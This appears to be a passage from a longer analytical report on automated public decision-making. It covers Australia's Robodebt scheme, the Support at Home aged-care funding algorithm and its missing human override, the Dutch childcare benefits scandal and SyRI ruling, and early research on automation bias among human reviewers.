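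DHS accepted defeat in individual cases but kept the policy. It had some argument for doing so, since tribunal members disagreed about averaging and it considered itself free to prefer the rulings in its favour. It also suggested that appeals would be hard on the recipients who had won. But disagreement among tribunal members is a good reason to seek an authoritative ruling. DHS could have appealed if it thought Carney was wrong, and otherwise it should have stopped averaging.

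In August 2018, DSS received another warning, a draft opinion from the private law firm Clayton Utz that averaging was unlawful. DSS paid for the draft but did not have it finalised or pass it to DHS. Lawyers Weekly quotes Holmes's finding that disclosure of the draft should have prompted DHS to seek earlier advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions.

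### Masterton and Amato

A Federal Court judgment would have been public and much harder to ignore. On 4 February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the court for judicial review of her debt. DHS recalculated the debt five days later. The government then dropped it, and so could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Holmes found that DHS had set out to avoid a ruling on averaging.

Deanna Amato filed a second case in June. The government dropped her debt as well, but it had already taken her tax refund, so she could still claim A$92 in interest for the time it had held her money. In September the Solicitor-General advised that the government had no proper legal basis for debts that relied solely on averaging. DHS's successor, Services Australia, waited about five weeks to tell its minister and six to tell DSS. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising such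 debts.

Amato's hearing was due in early December, but the Canberra Times reported that the government conceded by letter the week before. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) announced that the court made orders agreed by both sides on 27 November. The government accepted that it had acted unlawfully in raising the debt, adding the 10% penalty and seizing the refund. Because the parties agreed, the judge did not hold a full hearing or have to rule on a contested argument about averaging. The court made a broader declaration only in 2021, when it approved a class action settlement. According to Level 27 Chambers, the declaration was that, subject to certain conditions, debt decisions that relied solely on averaging were invalid.

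Settling a weak case is normally good practice, since the claimant gets her money sooner and the public saves the cost of a trial. But the Robodebt settlements protected only the people who sued, and DHS kept using income averaging against others until more than nine months into Masterton's case.

### The Royal Commission's recommendations

Holmes reported on 7 July 2023. She found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017. The Ombudsman, the tribunal, the privacy regulator and the office that oversees government legal work had all failed to hinder it.

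The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that people affected by these decisions should have a clear path to review, and that departments should explain in plain language on their websites how they use automation and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated systems.

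These measures would probably not have been enough to stop Robodebt. Newspapers were already describing the averaging method in January 2017, but the public did not know about the 2014 legal advice or Carney's ruling. The proposed auditor would examine technical matters, fairness, bias and ease of use, but not expressly legal authority. Other recommendations address the cause more directly. Holmes wanted departments to attach any legal advice on the need for legislation to their Cabinet proposals, and the tribunal's successor to publish significant social security rulings.

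### Pintarich and the missing mental process

Robodebt's recipients could at least seek review of the computer's output, because the legislation attributed its decisions to the secretary. *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without such a provision. Pintarich owed tax and interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer entered details into a template program, which generated a letter. The letter stated that a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, would settle the account. Pintarich paid it. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

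He argued that the letter recorded a binding decision to waive the interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges who heard his appeal disagreed, holding that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had not concluded that the tax office should waive the interest. The office had therefore made no decision and remained free to make one.

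Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as agencies came to make decisions with little or no human thought. He also considered it unfair for an agency to send a letter that any reasonable person would read as a decision, and then disown it because of what an officer had or had not been thinking.

The majority regarded the facts as unusual, and their rule prevents the government from losing public money through a clerical error. But important Australian rights of review apply to "decisions". If a decision always requires a human mental process, an agency could weaken those rights by automating more completely. The majority's reasoning might sometimes help a citizen, who could argue that a demand had no legal force because nobody had considered it, though she would probably need a court to confirm this. Parliament can protect the rights of review by treating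 a computer's output as an official's decision, as it had already done for social security.

### Dates and losses

The debts were unlawful under law already in force when the scheme began in July 2015. Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, applied that law 20 months later, but the Department of Human Services (DHS) kept raising such debts for another 32 months. The government closed what remained of the scheme in June 2020.

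The Australian Greens, a political party, state in *Robodebt* that the government demanded A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people. It collected about A$751 million. In May 2020 it promised refunds, which it then estimated at A$721 million, covering 470,000 debts and about 373,000 people (Carney 2020). Holmes heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, examined a third death and was confident that there had been others.

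The government lost money too. It had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22, but the Attorney-General's Department puts the actual savings at A$406 million and the costs at A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

The class action settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million to the refunds and cancelled debts. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest for some of the roughly 648,000 people in the class. After the Royal Commission uncovered evidence of what officials had known, the claimants appealed against the settlement in 2024. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs. That would raise the government's net loss to about A$1.1 billion. The total of A$2.4 billion often given in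 press reports appears to include about A$1 billion in cancelled debts, which people had never owed.

The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average share is A$3,800. They can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026). The first individually assessed payments are not due until mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

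## Home care funding in Australia and the missing override

Since November 2025, an algorithm has set each applicant's funding in Australia's home care program for older people. The law stops officials from correcting its result, so the trained assessor who interviews an applicant may not change it, even if he thinks it is clinically wrong. In Robodebt, by contrast, the officials ignored a law that should have protected recipients.

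### From interview to budget

Australia's Support at Home program pays for services such as physiotherapy and cleaning so that people can stay out of nursing homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that includes 11 clinically validated tests. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable* that about one applicant in four is interviewed by phone rather than in person.

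One algorithm then sets the level of funding. Internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe three steps. The algorithm first accounts for what the person can do for herself, and then for how far her need for help is already met. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her case more complex than others with similar abilities and help. An official explained that this last step uses regression equations, formulas fitted to data on other people's cases. The result places her at one of eight funding levels, in a more basic program, or outside ongoing home support.

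Each level carries a quarterly budget, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home guidance for health professionals* (2025). Over a year, level 1 is worth A$10,731 and level 8 is worth A$78,106. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* reports that an error of one level costs a person A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. If help costs A$100 an hour, the smaller error takes away about one hour a week and the larger one nearly four.

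A second algorithm rates how urgently the person needs the money, using the assessor's information about her living arrangements and circumstances. It puts her in a priority category, which affects how long she waits. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile : en Australie, un algorithme fixe les droits des seniors* (2026) describes a complaint from a family whose mother has a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

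### A decision-maker without a choice

Under section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024, an assessment delegate, a person with authority to approve services, formally decides each applicant's funding level. But the delegate must follow criteria in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, and the department reads them as allowing only the level that the algorithm produces. Just before the launch, the department prepared to tell assessment organisations that assessors recommending ongoing home support must accept the algorithm's result, and could override it only to recommend something else, such as end-of-life care or a place in a nursing home. It planned no exception for First Nations applicants, though assessors could choose culturally appropriate tests for them.

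The software kept an override button for the permitted cases and prompts assessors who use it to give a reason. The department planned to monitor the button and raise any unauthorised use with the organisation concerned. Assessors therefore seem to have had the practical means to change a funding level but no legal authority to do so.

Many assessors had expected to be able to override the algorithm. HelloCare (2026) reports that they had heard they could apply their clinical judgement to its results, but that this ability was removed at launch without public consultation. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the IAT, called the result a betrayal of what the group had intended.

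The arrangement also weakens judicial review. In the invented case of Nora Bell, the minister could waive the savings limit, so a program that never considered a waiver would unlawfully fetter that discretion. If the department reads section 81-10 correctly, a delegate has no discretion to fetter. A court would have little reason to set aside a funding level that followed the rules, however badly it suited the person. To succeed, the person would have to show that the assessor recorded their circumstances wrongly or that the rules were invalid.

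The department's reading may have a weakness. Two weeks before the launch, one of its officials noted that the Rules set out the first two steps of the algorithm but not the regression equations in the third. A delegate therefore can't work out the final level from the Rules alone, and a court might ask what legal basis makes those equations binding on the delegate.

### The argument for consistency

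The department barred overrides mainly because it thought people with similar needs should receive similar funding. It also pointed out that money for aged care is limited. These are serious reasons, because with overrides an applicant's budget could depend on which assessor she got or how hard her family argued. The assessors work for organisations that share A$1.5 billion in five-year government contracts, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. Those organisations do not pay for the care they recommend. If the total budget is fixed, a generous override for one person may also mean a longer wait for another.

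But the algorithm guarantees only that identical answers lead to identical funding. Two assessors may record the same person's needs differently, especially if one visits her and the other phones. An assessor who disagrees with a result but can't change it also has a reason to adjust the answers. Those adjustments would be harder to detect than an override with a recorded reason.

A tool can give consistent results that are wrong. The Hindustan Times article explains that the best way to test a needs assessment is to follow people and find out whether the services they received led to good outcomes. There is no public evidence that anyone did this for the IAT. Instead, experts used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support they would need. The article warns that the error rates of the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them. But errors can also cancel out, so only a test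 of the whole system would show the overall error.

The department relied heavily on a trial that ran from April to July 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) live trial final report 2023* (2024) calls the version in that trial a prototype. The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the data and found that assessors rarely used the cognitive tests during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the incontinence and depression scales, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them.

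Taylor Fry assessed whether the trial data could support a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It advised running such a system for a period without letting it directly affect funding. The firm said it had not examined whether the algorithm would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker. The trial therefore gave the department data to build an algorithm, but little evidence for making the algorithm's results final. Only experiments can settle the separate question of whether overrides by assessors would make those results more accurate.

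### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he agreed that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. But he did not think the department had properly understood the law it was applying, and wrote that it "may still not" understand "key components of the legal framework it created" (Orange City Life, *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*).

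Anderson also found that the department had not followed the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on openness and independent audits. He wrote that without more openness, the IAT was a "technological black box".

The department could have fixed much of this earlier. In October 2025, while discussing the recommendation on openness with colleagues, the official who described the regression equations wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". This is compatible with Anderson's description, because the official meant that an expert with the equations could follow the calculation, while Anderson was describing what outsiders could see. This was the easiest to remove of the three kinds of opacity that Sales described, since the department only had to publish the algorithm. It released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October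 2026, almost a year after the official's email. Anderson approved of this step but could not yet tell whether it would let independent specialists recalculate a person's result.

Anderson was equally critical of the consultation. The department had defended the algorithm by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to refine the calculation. He found that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises The Guardian's coverage, adds that the department held no meaningful consultation on the current model. The department also failed to enforce the quality controls in its contracts with assessment organisations, and did not check that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications.

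These last failures undermine the argument for consistency, because the algorithm depends on the answers that assessors enter. They also complicate the argument for overrides, because an assessor without the right qualifications may also be bad at correcting the algorithm. If Parliament allows overrides, the department will need to check that the assessors making them are qualified.

Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received the wrong level. His criticisms concern the law and the system's design and administration. The Aged Care Guide reports that Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the system to Robodebt. The two share secrecy and weak testing, but every Robodebt demand based on averaged income lacked a legal basis, whereas many of the IAT's results may be lawful and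 correct.

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important was that Parliament let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower plan for complex cases.

### Reviews and the new escalation route

An older person who disagrees with her funding level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. A supporter registered with the program can ask on her behalf. About 800 people had requested a review by the time of the Hindustan Times article. The Aged Care Guide gives outcomes for 541 requests. Reviewers confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and the other 102 failed because the person asking had no legal standing.

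Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the decisions on which they reached a conclusion. People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and see it through, so this figure is not the algorithm's error rate. It also doesn't show what caused the mistakes. Reviewers normally have to apply the same law as the original decision-maker, so they could correct a wrong answer about someone's mobility but would have trouble correcting a formula that gave mobility too little weight. Applicants often don't know how the system scored them, which makes either kind of mistake hard to identify.

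In July 2026 the government announced another route for complex cases. CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026) explains that delegates would be able to refer these cases to the department when the algorithm's result did not reflect the person's needs. Ageing Australia, an industry body that welcomed the change, said the System Governor, the office that runs the program, would make the final decision. On 16 October the government gave more details of a review for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to begin in January 2027.

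This route could correct a faulty result if the law gives the System Governor a power that delegates lack. It would also keep decisions consistent by concentrating them in one office. But the person who met the applicant would still have to persuade someone who had not, while the applicant could be waiting for care. Anderson doubted that the July plan was enough. If the department accepts only a few exceptional cases, the route will do little for someone with ordinary needs whose budget is one level too low.

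The government also promised an independent review of both algorithms, with a report to Parliament in the first half of 2027.

### Bills on overrides and automated decisions

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 without waiting for these reviews. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, states that the Senate passed the bill but the government was blocking it in the House of Representatives. In November a Senate committee made 19 recommendations on Support at Home, including changing the law immediately to allow overrides. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that the committee extended its inquiry until November 2027 and that its Labor members reserved their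 views for the final report.

Broader reform has also been slow. The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in July 2023. The government closed a consultation on one in January 2025 and committed to a framework in July 2026. In the meantime, the information commissioner surveyed 23 agencies. In September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House, introduced her own bill.

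During those years the Ombudsman kept finding problems with automated decisions. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments* describes an investigation of software that enforced jobseekers' obligations. Parliament had changed the law on cancelling payments, but the agencies had not updated their system to match. According to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025), 964 people had their payments unlawfully cancelled between April 2022 and July 2024. In September 2025, two months before Support at Home began, the Commonwealth Ombudsman urged agencies in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) to be willing to check automated decisions.

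A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities, would go further in the other direction. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* explains that the scheme is moving towards software that generates a person's budget after an assessment of her needs. The bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", decisions that require judgement and not just calculation. Checking whether an applicant is under 65 takes only arithmetic, but two careful officials could disagree about how much help she needs to live a reasonable life.

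Australian social security law already treats a computer's output as an official's decision, which avoids the problem in *Pintarich* and preserves the right to a review. Doing the same for decisions that require judgement is riskier. German law allows full automation only where an official has no discretion, because the program then only applies a settled rule. When a program is used to make a judgement, its designers have to decide in advance which factors count and how much weight each gets, and the people affected may never see those choices. A right of review protects them only if the reviewer can make the judgement afresh.

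The NDIS bill has met strong opposition, including thousands of submissions to a Senate inquiry. World Socialist Web Site's *Australia* (2026), an openly hostile account, reports that the committee had issued an interim report by 1 July 2026 and predicts that the government will push the bill through.

### Dates and losses so far

Oversight came faster than it did for Robodebt. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, asked the aged care minister about the missing override on 9 February 2026, about three months after the launch (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The Ombudsman began investigating two months after her question and reported just before the program's first anniversary. His recommendations do not bind the government, and 13 months after the launch assessors still cannot change a funding level. Binding rules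 excluded the override from the first day, so the delay does not come from a gap in the law.

Nobody has measured how many people received the wrong level. Every 1,000 people whom the algorithm places one level too low together lose between A$5.3 million and A$20 million in care each year. Placing people one level too high would cost the government similar amounts.

More than 6,400 people died while waiting for Support at Home funding, according to figures from early 2026 cited by HeadTopics. The queue existed before the algorithm. The petition quotes a finding by the television program Four Corners that more than 4,800 people died waiting for care in 2024–25, before Support at Home began. An override could move an urgent case forward but would not pay for more places. On 30 June 2026 more than 106,000 people were still waiting for their approved level of help, although the government had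 underspent by A$1.4 billion in the previous financial year. The minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' lack of capacity, but their association said they could have served another 30,000 people.

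## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and made many of them repay money they had already spent on daycare. The officials who examined these cases had the power to decide them, unlike the assessors in Australia's home care program. Parents could also appeal to the courts, but for years neither safeguard stopped the practice.

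Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the benefit, introduced in 2005, covers part of the cost of registered daycare for parents who work or study. Parents on low incomes can receive up to 96% of the cost, and those on high incomes a third. The tax office pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards, so any parent may later have to repay some of the money.

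Paying before checking also makes fraud easier. A criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and kept most of the money. The case strengthened a campaign against benefit fraud that had begun around 2011.

### A score without reasons

From 2013 the tax office used a risk classification model to choose which applications its staff should check. The fullest account is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared new applications with them on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and the daycare centre, and combined the results into a score from 0 to 1. A high score meant an application resembled earlier incorrect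 ones.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, but not enough on its own to make it high. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch. The tax office dropped the indicator in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped predict errors.

According to one employee, officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. The tax office said that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that. It approved low-scoring applications automatically.

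The officials knew that the model had selected a file, but not which indicators had raised its score. They therefore could not tell whether the score was high because of a suspicious address or merely because the parent had a foreign passport. They could withhold payment and ask the parent for documents. Amnesty International adds that they could label a parent a fraudster for even the smallest error, and that parents who asked what was wrong with their documents often got no answer.

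An official who is told that a file is high-risk, but not why, has a reason to keep looking until she finds something, and is prone to automation bias. Withholding the reasons could have made the officials' check more independent if the tax office had mixed the selected files with randomly chosen ones. Staff also had little reason to drop a doubtful case, because the tax office expected its fraud controls to recover enough money to pay for themselves.

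The head of the benefits division said that the model was meant to catch mistakes early, before they led to large repayments. This was a sensible purpose, since a parent who learns of a missing document in February can still supply it, but it required officials to treat mistakes as something to correct.

### How a €200 shortfall became a €14,400 debt

The tax office could reclaim a parent's whole benefit because of a missing signature on the daycare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of her own contribution. The size of her debt did not depend on her score.

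Suppose a mother on a low income had daycare costs of €15,000. The state paid 96% of this, or €14,400, and she paid only €400 of the remaining €600. If she had lost only the benefit on the unpaid €200, she would have owed €192. Under the tax office's all-or-nothing reading of the law, she owed the full €14,400. A parent on a high income who made the same mistake owed about €5,000, because he had received less benefit.

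The tax office's collection policy added to the harm. If the office had labelled a parent a fraudster, it automatically assumed intent or gross negligence when she had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000. It then refused to let her pay in instalments. The mother in the example would exceed both limits, although neither is evidence of her intent.

The model therefore influenced who came under suspicion, while the law and the collection policy determined the financial consequences. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents who have all underpaid by about €200, suppose the model leads officials to check 5% of the Dutch parents and 10% of the foreign parents. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the Dutch parents together owe €720,000 and the foreign parents €1.44 million. Checking 7.5% of each group would end the unequal treatment, but the total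 would still be €2.16 million. Changing only the rule, to a proportionate one, would cut the total to €28,800, but foreign parents would still owe twice as much as Dutch parents, so both the model and the rule needed to change.

The model probably did not select most of the victims. At 100 files a month, it would have sent officials about 8,200 files between the start of 2013 and October 2019, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 victims. The number of files may have been higher, because the tax office described the selection rule differently. But staff also found suspects in other ways, especially by investigating daycare agencies and searching databases by nationality. After one fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, officials themselves chose to investigate all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

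### Why the highest court agreed with the tax office

A parent could file an objection with the tax office, then appeal to a district court and finally to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases. For years this court upheld the all-or-nothing reading, under which a parent who could not show that she had paid all her daycare costs had no right to any benefit. The general law on income-dependent benefits also provided that a person owes the amount of a recovery "in its entirety", and the judges read this as requiring the tax office to recover the full amount.

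Dutch administrative law requires officials to weigh people's interests and avoid disproportionate harm, but only where a statute leaves them a choice. The constitution also bars judges from reviewing whether Acts of Parliament are constitutional. The judges decided that the benefits law left officials no choice, so they saw no room to consider whether having to pay €14,400 for a €200 mistake was reasonable. Australia's home care delegates are in a similar position today if the health department has read its rules correctly.

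A single strict reading meant that parents were treated alike and lower courts knew what to expect. But it also meant that each new appeal got the same answer, and warnings from outside had little effect. Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. In March 2017 a lawyer at the tax office, Sandra Palmen, advised it to compensate parents caught up in one of its investigations, but her superiors did not act on her advice. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families.

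On 23 October 2019 the court changed its position. It ruled that a parent who had paid part of her costs was entitled to the benefit for that part, and that the tax office did not have to recover the full amount and must weigh the consequences for the parent. Parliament had not amended the provisions, so the court could have read them this way earlier. In November 2021 the court reviewed its own role and concluded that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

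### The inquiry and the fines

Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in July 2020, and the committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December. The committee found violations of basic principles of the rule of law and blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax office. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

The data protection authority had begun its own investigation after a tip in April 2017. That July the tax office told the authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. Nearly two years later the head of the benefits division admitted that this was wrong or incomplete. Computable reports that in May 2018 tax systems still held the dual nationality of 1.4 million people. Like the Ombudsman in the Robodebt affair, the authority lost time because the body it was investigating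 gave it false information.

In July 2020 the authority found that the tax office had broken data protection law in three ways. It had stored second nationalities that it did not need, used nationality in the risk model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The authority classed the last two as discriminatory. Nationality is somewhat relevant to the benefit, because foreigners must be living in the country lawfully to receive it. But the model treated being foreign as a sign of risk in itself, without checking whether they were living there lawfully.

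The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for these violations. *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a timeline by the law firm Holla, dates the fine to 7 December 2021 and lists another of €3.7 million on 12 April 2022. The second fine concerned a fraud blacklist. According to a document published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the tax office used the list between November 2013 and February 2020 to record and share suspicions and information requests about at least 244,273 people and 30,000 business owners. Staff also consulted it when they built risk models.

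The two fines moved money from one part of the state to another and together equal about 0.1% of what the state has since spent on redress, but they established that the practices were unlawful. The problem also went beyond childcare. A review in Officiële Bekendmakingen (2025) found that another tax risk system, RAM, had treated people differently by nationality without any known justification. The tax office had avoided supervision of RAM for years by not reporting it.

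### The SyRI judgment

In February 2020 a civil court stopped a different Dutch fraud detection system before anyone had shown that it had harmed a particular person. System Risk Indication (SyRI) allowed municipalities and national agencies to combine their data on residents, including work, tax, benefit and housing records. Software compared the data with a secret risk model and reported people who might deserve an investigation. A group of civil society organisations, joined by a trade union, had sued the state.

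The District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that the state may intrude on private life to fight fraud, but held that the law must strike a fair balance and include adequate safeguards. The state would not disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that people could change their behaviour to avoid detection, so neither residents nor the judges could check how SyRI worked or whether it discriminated. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) highlights the court's finding that people could neither anticipate the intrusion nor guard against it.

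The judges also quoted the advisory division of the Council of State. It had warned in 2018 that the human user of a self-learning system does not understand why the system finds a link, so an authority that relies on the system even partly cannot properly justify its decisions. The officials who checked childcare files were in this position. At the time of the warning, the Council's separate appeals division was still upholding the tax office's recoveries.

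The organisations could sue without a victim's file because Dutch civil law lets foundations and associations defend the general interests they exist to protect. They also challenged the legislation itself. The state violates people's privacy when it analyses their data without adequate safeguards, even if nobody loses a benefit. The state therefore had to justify the whole system, and its secrecy about the system weakened its case. In a parent's appeal, by contrast, the judge asked whether she had paid her full contribution, and even complete knowledge of the risk model would not have changed the answer.

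A similar lawsuit against the childcare model might have ended the model's use of nationality years earlier. It would not have cancelled anyone's debt, because the all-or-nothing rule applied however a parent came to the tax office's attention. The SyRI ruling did not ban risk profiling, and the court might have allowed a system with published indicators and independent checks.

### Compensation

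About 69,000 people applied for compensation before the general deadline at the end of 2023. According to the government's answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), there were 43,753 recognised victims at the end of 2025. Each receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is €40,400. The government had spent about €6.9 billion by then and has budgeted €11.3 billion in total. Only about €1.7 billion of the amount spent went to these basic awards. The programme also deals with debts and provides legal aid and help from municipalities.

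A flat minimum payment spares parents from having to prove every loss, but the government still had to decide who qualified. Its first quick check rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all those recognised. Judges have also ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide by a certain date, and it missed the date in 14,083 of those cases.

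Parents who lost more than the basic award covers, such as a home or a job, can claim extra. By March 2026 about 19,000 had done so and 3,300 had received a settlement or decision. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) explains that the commission assessing actual losses would have needed another 15 years to clear its queue of about 9,000 parents, so the government asked them to choose a faster route based on standard amounts. Palmen, the lawyer who gave the 2017 advice, is now the state secretary in charge of compensation. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, she has warned that the most popular route handles about 300 claims a month and needs to reach 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target.

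More people may still become entitled to damages. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about a ruling published on 25 November 2026 that made the state liable to a victim's children. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, the tax office had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from the family over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. In 2017 it began taking part of the mother's pay, which left her €1,359 a month from a gross salary of about €3,718. She said she had lost her home twice.

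The court held that the benefit rules protect the parent who applies, not her children. But the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child required the state to consider the children's interests, and the state could have foreseen what the debts would do to the family. The court called the case exceptional, so other children will have to prove that the state was careless towards them too.

### Reform of administrative law

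A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy and public services, recommended reforming the General Administrative Law Act, which sets the basic rules for how Dutch public bodies deal with people. It called for more personal contact between officials and citizens. In a Tweede Kamer debate, a member recalled that parliament had added a right to make mistakes and a demand for understandable language.

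The government has been preparing a bill, but progress has been slow. In January 2025, Van Baarle (2025) pointed out in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle* that it had no funding. The coalition agreement later included the bill. On 23 June 2026, the interior minister, Heerma (2026), told parliament in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* that the government would revise important parts of the bill and introduce it in stages, to take more account of what agencies can manage, but the letter gave no date. A narrower bill on enforcement in social security has moved faster, and the Tweede Kamer (2026) passed it on 2 July.

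The court's 2019 rulings already require proportionate decisions on childcare benefit, so parents do not have to wait for the general reform to get one. The reform matters more for people who never reach a court, and for other laws that officials still read as leaving them no choice.

Changing the benefit itself could prevent more debts than either bill. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026) reports that the government plans to fund daycare providers directly instead of paying parents an advance they may have to repay. Across all Dutch benefits, people still received 576,000 large repayment demands in 2024. The benefits office suspended its intensive checks in 2020 because of the scandal and began to restart them in stages in 2025. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare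 benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

### Dates and losses

The tax office started using its risk model in 2013, and the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the benefits law more than six years later. The data protection authority took over three years to get from the first tip to its findings, and another 17 months to impose a fine. The court and the authority both relied mainly on law already in force when the model was introduced. The benefits law dated from 2005, and the Netherlands had a data protection act long before the GDPR took effect in 2018.

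By the end of 2025 the state had spent about €158,000 for each recognised victim, almost four times the average basic award. Part of that money went to children, extra claims and assessing applicants the state turned down, so the figure reflects the cost of late redress rather than what each family lost. When members of parliament asked in March 2026 how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives, the government said it could not give a number.

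## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct machines

Officials at the Dutch tax office could have cleared any parent the risk model flagged, but their involvement did not prevent the childcare scandal. Laws in many countries still rely on human reviewers to catch a machine's mistakes. Researchers have tested whether judges, caseworkers, bankers and recruiters catch them. In most of the studies below, reviewers missed many errors or overturned correct results, though staff at one American child welfare hotline did better.

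### Automation bias and selective adherence

Researchers first noticed automation bias among aircraft crews. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes two errors it causes. An official makes an omission error if she overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it, and a commission error if she follows the software's advice when it is wrong. A 2012 review of 74 papers found the bias in many fields. People can also reject a tool that is usually right, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

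Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits what one already believes, in three Dutch experiments with 2,854 participants in total. Each participant played a school board member deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts, and saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a numerical prediction of future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

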